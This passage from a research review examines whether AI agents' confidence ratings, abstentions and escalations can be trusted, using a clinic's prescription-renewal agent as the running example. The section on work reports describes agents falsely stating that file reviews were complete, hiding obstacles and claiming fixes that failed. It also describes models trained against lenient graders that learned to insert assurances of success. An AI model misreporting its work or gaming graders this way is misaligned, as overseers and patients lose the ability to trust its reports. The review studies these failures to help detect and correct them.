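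Li and colleagues compared a scaffold that interrupted the agent whenever its confidence dropped with one that let it finish and restarted the task if its final confidence was low. The second gave more accurate answers with a similar number of steps. For a renewal agent, this favours a check just before it sends the prescription, when it has finished reading and can still start again.

Even so, the final confidence reports were unsafe to use as probabilities. They averaged 65%, with a calibration error of 0.34. Flagging every answer with confidence below 90% would have caught about 76% of the failures, but because 62% of all runs failed, roughly a third of the unflagged answers would still have been wrong.

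Several differences could explain why these agents ranked their work so much better than those in Kaddour's experiment. An agent that has found a page matching every clue has good evidence that its answer is right, whereas a patch can look right and fail in a part of the program that nobody opened. Li's agents also rated their own work with the whole search still in context, while Kaddour's reviewers saw only the patch and couldn't run it. Programming itself isn't the obstacle, since three of Li's models reached a final AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 on command-line tasks, where agents run commands and see the results. Their confidence halfway through was also more informative than in the search tasks, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78, perhaps because commands that change files make it harder to switch direction.

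On this account, self-assessment works best when the task itself provides feedback. A prescription renewal gives little, because the pharmacy system accepts a wrong dose as readily as a right one.

The closest comparison on newer models suggests that an agent's stated confidence is a middling signal of whether it is right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the confidence that 16 systems stated in the hospital-record audits of CliniCARE-Bench. The AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, with 0.68 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.64 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 was right in 76% of all cases and in 83% of the half it was most confident about. That is useful for deciding which verdicts to check first, but far too weak to let half of them through unchecked. More accurate systems were no better at ranking their own verdicts, so a clinic can't assume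 that a stronger model will judge its own work better.

In experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat their step-count baseline.

### Knowing when to ask

A single confidence score can't distinguish an unclear request from conflicting evidence, and the patient could clear up only the request. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates these cases by having the model give two ratings at every step: its confidence in the next action, and how incomplete the request is, from 0 (only one interpretation is possible) to 1 (critical details are missing). When the second rating reaches 0.5, the agent has to ask for clarification.

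To test this, Matsnev took simulated shopping and household tasks and removed details from half of them. "Put a mug on the desk", for instance, might become "put a mug somewhere". Five models had to ask about the incomplete requests and get on with the others. Matsnev scored them by F1, which combines precision, the share of questions that were necessary, with recall, the share of incomplete requests that prompted a question:

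F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The two ratings worked better than a single confidence score on both sets of tasks, and raised F1 by 73% on the household ones. But the models still averaged an F1 of only 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping. An agent that asked for clarification every time would score 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Models also differed a lot. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 rarely asked an unnecessary question but missed about half of the incomplete requests, and on shopping it missed about nine in ten.

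In the same study, Matsnev tested whether confidence in the actions could predict failure, and concludes that it is useful for ranking runs but can't serve as a probability without recalibration. GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every prompt and on every benchmark, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66. Its ranking was good in the simpler simulations. With the most basic prompt, its final confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 on shopping and 0.85 on household tasks, but only 0.42 on copies of real websites, which is worse than guessing. Even the ranking therefore has to be tested in the setting where the agent will work.

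The way a developer combines the scores can also make them seem more informative than they are. On the household tasks, Matsnev took the geometric mean of the confidence scores from every step, to adjust for the number of steps. This gave an AUROC of 0.91. Replacing every score with a random number gave 0.92. Failed runs were longer, and the geometric mean of random numbers tends to fall as more numbers are included, so the formula was mostly measuring length.

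Asking for ratings also seems to make agents less successful. The average success rate over all five models and benchmarks fell from 28.6% with the basic confidence prompt to 27.0% with the two ratings. GPT-5.1's success rate on the copied websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%, though part of that drop may be chance because each condition had only 100 tasks. In the failed runs, Matsnev found that some agents debated at length whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to the action.

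Developers now build models to ask for missing information. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fills in routine gaps from context, asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. A clinic could test this claim as Matsnev did, by deleting the medicine's name from half of its old requests and counting the questions the model asks.

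### Preference for one's own output

An agent might overrate its work because it recognises its own style. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini estimate how likely their own and each other's patches were to succeed. Both models rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher. GPT's average estimate was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. The simplest reading is that GPT's patches looked better to both models, and they did succeed more often in the main experiment. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

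Models can also be biased when they grade answers. Kaddour and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that language models recognise and favour their own output, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), who found this preference even when the model's own answer was objectively worse. This matters when an agent has to compare its draft with someone else's. If a clinician had written "hold until kidney test" in the record, a renewal agent with this bias might read the note and still prefer its own plan to renew.

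### Whether agents report what they did

An agent's reports of its work are easier to check for truth than its confidence is, because the trajectory records what it did. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service. The files fitted comfortably into each model's context window, nothing was broken, and the researchers asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. They then compared its final response with its tool calls, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

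By that lenient standard, the agents still left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the final response was misleading. It either stated that the review was complete or failed to mention the gap. The models misled in different ways, as the results for 100 runs each show:

| Model | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely stated that the review was complete |
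|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely reported a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. Smyth and colleagues make no assumption about intent. An agent may have lost track of which files it had opened, or it may have written the kind of summary that normally follows a review. Either way, its context already contained the record that contradicted its summary.

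Coding agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported statement in 37% of them. In a separate collection of 339 statements that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them, 69% overstated how well the task had gone. One agent said it had fixed a database by adding the missing tables, but its code had discarded every instruction to create a table because each one began with a comment. The user found out only by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

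Fixing such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time. That much extra work is tolerable in programming. The equivalent for the renewal agent would be writing "reviewed all outside records" in a note when it had opened two of five. No error message would prompt anyone to question the note.

Agents' admissions of failure look far more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build or improve other agents, and compared their final reports with the record. In all nine reports that conflicted with the record, the agent had claimed to be finished. In one of them, Qwen3.6 described its web-research agent as complete and validated, with every citation working, although feedback one round earlier had said that none of the citations matched. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted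 partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. A clinic could reasonably act on an agent's statement that it couldn't find a discharge letter, but check the tool calls when the agent says it has read the letter.

Leaving an obstacle out of a report can mislead as much as a false statement. Smyth and colleagues cite an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026), who gave agents tasks made impossible by broken tools or missing files. Some agents concealed the obstacle and reported success. Telling agents to disclose such gaps doesn't fully solve the problem, since the agents in Smyth and colleagues' study misreported how much they had covered even though the prompt had asked about it. Test results may also be a poor guide to daily work, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

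### Training agents to recognise and admit failure

Training can teach a model to overstate its success. If a grader reads the final report without checking the work, a confident report earns a higher score than an honest account of a half-finished job. Yang, He and colleagues describe two cases from other research. In one, a model that simulated the results of tool calls learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate. In the other, an assistant learned to end its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, until its developers added a rule against the assistant judging its own performance.

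Developers can instead reward an accurate forecast of failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* does this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in simulated household tasks, text adventures and online shopping. At every step the agent states its confidence *c* that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends with outcome *Y* (1 or 0), each step earns a reward based on the Brier score:

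reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

If the true chance of success is *p* and the agent states *c*, its average reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)², which is highest when *c* equals *p*. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average by stating 30%, but only 0.43 by stating 90%. Overstating its chances therefore lowers the agent's average reward, as long as the reward depends on the real outcome and not on someone's impression of the report.

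In household tasks, this training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. The model's ability to tell successful attempts from failures in the first few steps improved less, with AUROC rising by 0.05 to 0.10 depending on the version of the reward. The gains looked larger when the model trained on recorded attempts. In shopping, the AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85, and the most confident tenth of steps were about four times as likely as the average step to come from successful attempts. But a formula that used only the step number and the output length scored 0.80 there, and it matched or beat the trained confidence in the other two settings. After the researchers removed the influence of both factors, the trained model's confidence still helped predict success, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained model's confidence barely did.

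The paper also separates two abilities that an overall score combines. The trained agent became better at recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A renewal agent with the first ability might learn to hand off patients with transplanted kidneys, but still not notice that it had misread the date on a particular patient's blood test.

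A model that can predict failure may still not admit a fault. It could give a well-calibrated estimate of 60% and still write that it had read a letter it never opened. Training against that would require rewarding reports that match the trajectory, so a person or a system would have to compare the two. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each statement in a report with the agent's record. It scored 93% on a measure that weighs faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points higher than the same model given a one-line request to find unfaithful statements. They suggest using such checks as feedback in training.

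A clinic could apply that kind of training to its renewal agent, because the tool calls show which records the agent opened. Training the agent to forecast whether it will succeed would be much harder, because the clinic may never learn which of last year's renewals were wrong, whereas the simulated household shows at once whether the mug is on the desk.

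## Whether medical models recognise missing knowledge and missing information

Medical exams come with an answer key, unlike a clinic's past renewals. Researchers can also delete the right answer or a vital fact from an exam question, so that a careful model should decline to answer it.

In January 2025, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues published a test of this kind, MetaMedQA, in *Nature Communications*. According to Nazzal's summary, their paper, *Large language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, reported that models could do well on standard medical questions and still fail to recognise when the correct answer was missing or when there were gaps in their own knowledge.

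### Questions about an organ that doesn't exist

MetaMedQA has 1,373 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each has four ordinary options, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, count 1,096 questions whose right answer is an ordinary option, 115 where it is "None of the above", and 162 where it is "I don't know". Some of those 162 are malformed, and 100 are about the Glianorex, a fictional organ. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented the organ and generated textbooks about it to test a model's reasoning separately from what it had memorised.

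*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) reproduces a question about who is most likely to have "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder", which is fictional. ChatGPT picked a man with a strong family history and a relevant genetic variant, as a good exam-taker would if guessing.

GPT-4o, the best model in the original test, chose "I don't know" for only 3.7% of the questions that called for it. With prompts warning that some questions might be unanswerable, it did so for 44% to 52%. Newer models have improved unevenly:

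| Model | All questions right | Chose "None of the above" when right | Chose "I don't know" when right | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 56.4% | 19.1% | 25.9% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.82 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 73.9% | 8.6% | 0.80 |

The GPT-6 Sol figures come from Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, and the other two rows from *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026). The GPT-5.5 test also asked the model whether it needed more information, which may have hinted that some questions had no answer. GPT-6 Sol got no such hint, so it probably hasn't lost an ability that GPT-5.5 had. If a hint makes that much difference, the score partly measures how the model responds to cues about the expected answer.

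The scoring can also make a model look more reckless than it is. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to answer options instead of writing text. On the 100 Glianorex questions, it chose an ordinary option 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" 10 times. The 38 "None of the above" answers count as failures, although rejecting every statement about a fictional organ poses little danger.

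GPT-6 Sol's confidence is more worrying. It got 237 questions wrong, and it stated at least 90% confidence in 180 of them.

Hills objects that models can evaluate their answers and only need to be asked. When Hills followed the Glianorex answer with "Could you be wrong?", ChatGPT replied that the disorder appeared to be hypothetical. It also recognised that a disease Hills had just invented was fictional. A scaffold could easily add this question to every case. But Hills tried it on only three examples, all with a known flaw, so they don't show what happens after a sound answer. Theron's models often abandoned correct reasoning when someone inserted doubt, and if a model finds reasons for doubt every time, a clinic can't use those doubts to sort cases.

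### Why abstention and confidence must be read together

Tahermazandarani and colleagues took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the right answer to each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so abstaining was the only correct choice. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model's stated confidence was above 80%.

| Model | Abstained | Answered wrongly | Confident errors | Average confidence |
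|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 18.6% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 42.8% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 63.2% | 42.4% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 97% |

(Llama's row contains a mistake in the original, since a model can't make more confident errors than errors.)

GPT-5 seldom chose the option to abstain, but it often expressed doubt in its confidence rating instead. An action gate that escalated only abstentions would let through 309 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 404 of GPT-5's, which makes GPT-4o look safer. If the gate also escalated every answer with a confidence of 80% or less, it would let through 214 wrong answers from GPT-4o and only 93 from GPT-5.

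On the unaltered questions, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with an average confidence of 81%, so a gate at 80% confidence would probably stop many of its correct answers too. A clinic choosing between the two models would have to take those lost answers into account.

If the clinic had compared the models by calibration error, it would have favoured GPT-4o (0.49) over GPT-5 (0.60), even though GPT-5 made fewer than half as many confident errors. GPT-5's calibration error may be higher partly because it sometimes abstained and stated low confidence. The formula treats that response as a right answer with too little confidence, but the low confidence may have reflected doubt about the diagnosis.

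Llama's stated confidence also bore little relation to its token probabilities. It averaged 97%, while the probability Llama gave to its chosen option averaged 28%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The second premise of the safety argument fails here, because the stated confidence did not reflect the uncertainty in the token probabilities.

The test is somewhat unfair to the models, because it removes only the right option and leaves all the clinical facts in the question. A model that knows the missing answer could reasonably think that "insufficient information" is false. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used a clearer option, "None of the other answers is correct", and told models that the answer might not be listed. On 200 questions from the same Indian question bank, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini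 3.5 Flash still chose a wrong answer 25% to 41% of the time. On 300 US-style questions, they did so 8% to 16% of the time. These rates are far below GPT-5's 81%, but the models were newer and the instructions better, so it's hard to say how much each difference contributed.

In a separate experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the answers in place and added warnings to the prompt. The mildest warning was that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest was that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis, with an instruction to answer cautiously if uncertain. Confidence fell only slightly between no warning and the strongest one, by about one point for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama, two for Mistral and four for GPT-4o-mini.

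The warnings were untrue. Nothing was missing from these questions, so a model that read them carefully had no reason to become less sure. The researchers' conclusion that models fail to take in signals of uncertainty therefore goes too far. The warnings in MetaMedQA worked much better, perhaps because they told the model it could decline to answer and because some of the questions really had no answer.

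### When a fact is missing from the case

Deleting facts from questions comes closer to what happens in a clinic. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to remove key details from exam questions. They tested each question with and without those details, and with and without an option to abstain.

They measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of options that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. Some of the questions serve to fix a cut-off *q*. In the simpler of their two versions, an option then enters the set if

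1 − *p*(option) ≤ *q*

With a cut-off of 0.8, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 20%. If a model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the set contains the first two. A larger set indicates more uncertainty.

Offering the option to abstain generally enlarged the sets far more than deleting key facts did. Machcha and colleagues see this as a reason to offer the option. Some of the effect may be arithmetic, since the set has one more answer it can include. The result is also not very reassuring, because the models' uncertainty depended more on the list of choices than on the patient information they were given. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement, and Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their reasoning mode switched on.

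Human raters then judged a sample of the altered questions and thought abstaining was appropriate in 77.6% of them. When models abstained, the raters agreed 71% of the time, but the models abstained in only 13% of the cases that called for it. These results don't support Machcha and colleagues' inference that models rarely abstain without need, because a model that abstained at random would have been right 77.6% of the time, slightly more often than these models were. The percentages would also fit a sample of only 49 questions, with seven abstentions of which five were warranted, so they can't show whether models were more likely to abstain when facts were missing.

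A missing fact doesn't always matter, though, and a model that stops at every gap would be a nuisance. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a missing fact matters. It used 16 clinical scores, such as CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. CHADS₂ gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

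If a patient has had a stroke, the risk is high whether or not anyone recorded diabetes. If the only known point is for high blood pressure and nobody recorded diabetes, the total could be one or two, and the right answer is "unable to determine". In general, with a threshold *T* and the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow, a case is settled if

*S*(min) ≥ *T* or *S*(max) < *T*

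and unsettled otherwise. Watanabe and colleagues tested each model only on scores it had correctly explained, so ignorance of the rules can't account for its mistakes. With complete information, accuracy was nearly perfect. With items missing, the models did much worse on the unsettled cases. The table gives accuracy with a prompt to reason step by step, and then with an added instruction to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain:

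| Model | Settled, step by step | Settled, with caution | Unsettled, step by step | Unsettled, with caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 85% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 93% | 60% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 73% | 86% |

Each figure is based on a few dozen cases at most, so small differences mean little. The cautious prompt mostly helped with unsettled cases, but it also led Llama to decline cases it could have settled. Across all eight models and three prompts, better results on unsettled cases tended to come with worse results on settled ones. This suggests that much of the variation came from how readily the models abstained in general.

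In 102 of 125 errors, the model assumed a plausible value for the missing item, such as no diabetes, and calculated the score from that. Each model also reviewed the case and its own response in a separate session, but keeping only the answers it judged correct did not improve accuracy on unsettled cases. If the renewal agent rechecked "kidney function presumably normal", it might make the same assumption again.

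### A small model with mostly useful confidence

Nazzal got much better results when testing whether gpt-4.1-nano, a small model, could tell Alzheimer-type decline from depression. The 45 invented cases varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis, and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Nazzal presented each case with three wordings of the prompt, for a total of 135 trials, but scored the diagnosis in only 108 because the evidence in the other 27 was evenly balanced.

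The model was right in 93.5% of those, but its average confidence was 78%, so it was underconfident overall. Its confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell by about five points when information was missing. Confidence was about five points higher for right answers than for wrong ones after Nazzal adjusted for the strength and quality of the evidence and the wording of the prompt. In all 27 balanced trials, the model correctly reported that it needed more information.

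Conflicting evidence, however, had almost no effect on the model's confidence. This fits the earlier results for moderate Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting signs, where accuracy was 44% and confidence 73%. The model tended to choose depression in those cases, so a doctor who acted on its answer might treat the patient's mood and miss a progressive disease.

These nine trials make up 8% of the scored total but contain five of the model's seven errors. They come from only three invented patients, each presented in three wordings. The overall AUROC of 0.876 is imprecise because it compares 101 right answers with only seven wrong ones. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same cases, so its AUROC is undefined.

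### Whether medical models have metacognition

Nazzal presents the results as evidence against the view that medical models' confidence is uninformative, and they are, at least for this model and this diagnosis. But they don't contradict MetaMedQA's main finding, because the two tests measure different abilities. Nazzal's AUROC measures how well confidence ranks a model's answers, while MetaMedQA's recall measures how often the model declines when no ordinary answer is right. GPT-6 Sol has a respectable AUROC of 0.80 but chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the questions that required it.

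The same small model has been tested on both sets of questions, so different measures don't fully explain the difference in results. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 on Nazzal's cases and 0.58 on MetaMedQA, which is not much better than guessing. Nazzal's cases all involve one narrow choice, and the text shows how strong the evidence is, so the model's confidence can follow the evidence. MetaMedQA's exam questions cover all of medicine, and a model may get one wrong because it has learned something false, which it couldn't detect from the question. Yax and colleagues found the same weakness in trained confidence. On unfamiliar medical topics, it was more closely related to how consistently a model answered than to whether the model was right.

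Repeated sampling has this limit too. In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models and found that disagreement between a model's repeated answers to a question helps detect arbitrary errors but misses confident errors that the model makes every time. They recommend using disagreement to sort cases, but not to certify that an answer is right.

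The claim that current models "lack essential metacognition" is therefore too broad, although a good AUROC is not enough to refute it. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* proposes treating metacognition as several abilities that a model can have to different degrees, which fits the evidence better than a yes-or-no answer. Liu and colleagues consider it unclear whether models have real metacognition or imitate memorised patterns. A clinic doesn't need to settle that question, since a gate would work equally well in either case, provided the signal remained reliable for the clinic's own patients.

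### From exam questions to patients

Exam questions resemble the renewal agent's work in one respect, because the agent also picks from a short list: renew, order a test or escalate. Machcha and colleagues similarly describe multiple choice as a simple form of choosing an action.

However, a list of possible answers helps a model considerably. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report that on DiagnosisArena, a collection of difficult published cases, OpenAI's older o1 model chose the right diagnosis 61.9% of the time from four options but named it only 31.1% of the time without them. Godoy warned that models may also have seen public exams in training. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) note in *Medmarks* that leading models have largely mastered the basic recall that older medical tests measure, so their remaining errors on such tests are weak evidence of how they handle harder work.

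A model's stated confidence can be reliable on exam questions but unreliable on harder cases. When Jev stated at least 90% confidence, it was wrong about 7% of the time on the exam questions in MetaMedQA but 24% of the time on the harder cases in DiagnosisArena. GPT-6 Sol's confidence was much more reliable on the harder cases, with an AUROC of 0.77. A clinic that used exam results to set its confidence threshold for accepting a model's answers would have been badly misled about Jev, but not about GPT-6 Sol.

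Models also struggle with uncertainty that was not added deliberately. In PubMedQA, they judge whether the abstract of a real research paper supports an answer of "yes", "no" or "maybe". GPT-6 Sol answered "maybe" for only about a quarter of the 55 abstracts that experts had labelled that way.

Afrasyab tested whether models notice missing information by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 health chats. A safe reply would ask for the rest or at least point out what was missing. According to AI judges from other companies, Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if nothing were missing 8% of the time, Grok 4.3 21%, GPT-5.5 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 33%. The true rates may be higher because, on a sample of 50 replies, two independent clinicians approved of 52% and 70%, while the AI judges approved of 66% to 84%.

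Even here, the deleted text wasn't always needed for an answer. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened prompts and found that 14 were still answerable. The same problem ruined one of the exam experiments. After Afrasyab removed the patient's story from short Indian exam questions, models were scored as failing to abstain 86% to 92% of the time, mostly because the remaining question could still be answered.

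Doctors usually have the least information at the start of a case. A US team that tested 21 models found their reasoning still limited at initial diagnosis, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*. The renewal agent would also have to decide what to do about missing information, whereas a model answering an exam question only has to choose "insufficient information".

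## Whether clinical agents hand over the right cases

The third premise of the safety argument is that a model's warnings lead to the right action. Researchers have tested this premise in simulations, and Utah's prescription pilot has produced some data on real patients.

### Four hundred episodes with changing information

In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) apply the scoring scheme that Yao and colleagues proposed earlier. Their benchmark has 400 simulated episodes of routine healthcare work, such as updating a note, replying to a patient's message or routing a call to a nurse line. In each episode, the model chooses whether to do the task, ask for clarification, decline or escalate, and reports its confidence.

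The episodes come from 40 scenarios, each in two wordings and five versions:

- **Clean:** the information is complete and unambiguous.
- **Missing:** a decisive fact is absent.
- **Stale:** an outdated automatic summary appears after the newer information.
- **Conflict:** two sources contradict each other, or the patient plays down worrying findings.
- **Late risk:** a warning sign arrives only after the request.

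The right action depends on the version of the case. A model should handle a routine refill of a thyroid medicine, but ask for the dose if it is missing. If the patient mentions palpitations, tremor and weight loss, which suggest too much thyroid hormone, the model should escalate.

Zheng and colleagues tested five open models with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters. The prompt told them to check for each kind of problem and warned that a missed escalation does more harm than an unnecessary one. The results cover 320 episodes, 100 of which required escalation:

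| Model | Clean | Missing | Stale | Conflict | Late risk | Required escalations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 9% | 91% | 0% | 5% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 28% | 94% | 12% | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 69% | 94% | 78% | 88% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 44% | 61% | 41% | 19% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 84% | 78% | 48% |

The best model was right on 97% of clean episodes but missed about a third of the cases it should have escalated. Accuracy on clean cases mostly reflected each model's default action. Qwen3-1.7B did the task almost every time, which is usually right when the information is clean or merely stale. Gemma tended to ask questions, so it did well when a fact was missing but poorly when no fact was missing. A clinic that tested only clean cases would prefer Qwen3-1.7B to Gemma, even though Qwen3-1.7B missed twice as many escalations.

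What a model does instead of escalating also matters. In the 100 episodes that required escalation, Qwen3.5-9B escalated 68 times, asked a question 29 times and went ahead with the task three times. Qwen3-1.7B went ahead 91 times. A needless question at the renewal agent's action gate at least delays the prescription, whereas going ahead sends it. But asking a question can be dangerous if the patient needs urgent care. Several models treated chest tightness on exertion in a 58-year-old smoker as routine scheduling.

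Some models recognised the danger and still chose the wrong action. In one episode, a clinician asked for a patient to be given potassium because a morning result was low, even though a newer result was high, with a note that the sample might be damaged. Gemma described the danger correctly and then declined the task, with 95% confidence, instead of alerting anyone. In the case of the thyroid patient's new symptoms, it identified the likely cause but asked for clarification. Both are examples of the monitoring without control that Nelson and Narens described.

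Compared with a neutral prompt, the instructions in the prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct escalations from 52% to 68% but lowered Gemma's from 64% to 52%, because Gemma switched from escalating to asking. A developer who adds a safety checklist therefore has to test whether the model still escalates when it should, rather than asking.

### Escalating by confidence or by rule

The models stated 83% to 95% confidence on average, and the figure hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. Its AUROC for separating them ranged from 0.48 to 0.77. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a gate based on confidence alone could still reduce the harm, using this score:

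*U* = (right escalations + right non-escalations − 5 × missed escalations − unnecessary escalations) / episodes

Qwen3.5-9B correctly escalated 68 episodes, missed 32 that needed escalation, and unnecessarily escalated four of the other 220. Its score was (68 + 216 − 160 − 4) / 320, or 0.375. The researchers looked for the best confidence threshold on 80 separate episodes. For all five models, the policy they selected changed no decisions, so it brought no gain.

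Their search can't have included very strict thresholds, though, because escalating all 320 episodes would have scored −0.375, better than Qwen3-1.7B (−0.82) and Llama (−0.69) scored without a gate. Escalating everything would have saved no work, but for those two models it would have done less harm than having no gate.

Simple text rules did much better. They flagged phrases that suggest a contradiction, a missing fact or a dangerous symptom, and software overrode the model's choice when the combined risk was high enough. Together with the confidence score, the rules cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but they also sent 7% to 17% of the episodes that didn't need escalation to a person. For every model, the rules did as well or better without the confidence score.

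However, the rules were fragile. In a separate test, they caught all 30 phrases that matched their wording but none of 30 paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". A rule meant to detect a numb arm also flagged "pharmacy, lot number" because it contains "arm" and "numb".

The missed-escalation rates don't transfer to a hospital because one researcher decided the right actions without input from clinicians, and the test episodes came from only 32 scenarios. The models were also small, and any reasoning modes were turned off.

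Larger models are better at judging urgency, but they still make triage errors. Vatanparvar and colleagues graded agents on triage in PatientAgentBench, including whether they asked about symptoms before acting and recommended the right level of care. Claude Opus 4.8 passed in 88% of conversations, GPT-5.5 in 76%, and the two weakest models in 32%. Agents often carried out administrative requests without any clinical screening. This is worrying for a renewal agent, because nearly every request it receives looks administrative.

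Those pass rates may be too high. Conversations with little to triage got 4 out of 5 by default, and 3 was enough to pass, so the failure rate was probably higher for patients who needed triage. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were also the judges, although they couldn't see which model they were grading.

### A raw score or a simple flag

When an agent fails to escalate, it may have had no warning or may have ignored one. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by giving an agent a warning from another model. They trained an image model on 137,593 chest X-rays to detect eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. To measure its uncertainty, they ran it 30 times on each X-ray, switching off random parts of the network each time. The more its output varied,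 the less reliable the prediction was likely to be.

The image model's confidence alone separated its right predictions from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, and adding this measure of variation raised the AUROC to 0.77.

An agent built on GPT-5.1 then received the results for 500 X-rays. For each finding, it had to accept the image model's prediction or escalate, for example by ordering a second reading from a radiologist. Its prompt contained either the raw numbers or a flag that marked each finding as "elevated risk" or "normal". The prompts were otherwise identical.

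Software produced the flag by estimating the risk of error from earlier X-rays with known answers. It used the cut-off that maximised

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity here is the share of wrong predictions that the flag marks as risky, and specificity is the share of right predictions that it marks as normal.

When the agent had both the prediction and its uncertainty, it caught 63% of the image model's errors with raw numbers and 79% with the flag. Presentation mattered more than the extra information. With raw numbers, even when they included the uncertainty, the agent did no better than the best possible use of the prediction alone.

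The effect was largest among the half of findings where the image model was less reliable:

| Less reliable findings | Raw numbers | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Agent escalated | 66% | 84% |
| Agent committed to a wrong finding | 8.5% | 2.7% |

Most of that improvement came from committing less often. Of every 100 such findings, the agent committed to 34 with raw numbers and got 8.5 wrong, an error rate of 25%. With the flag, it committed to 16 and got 2.7 wrong. At the earlier error rate, it would have got about 4 of those 16 wrong, so roughly three-quarters of the reduction came from escalating more often and the rest from better choices about which cases to commit to.

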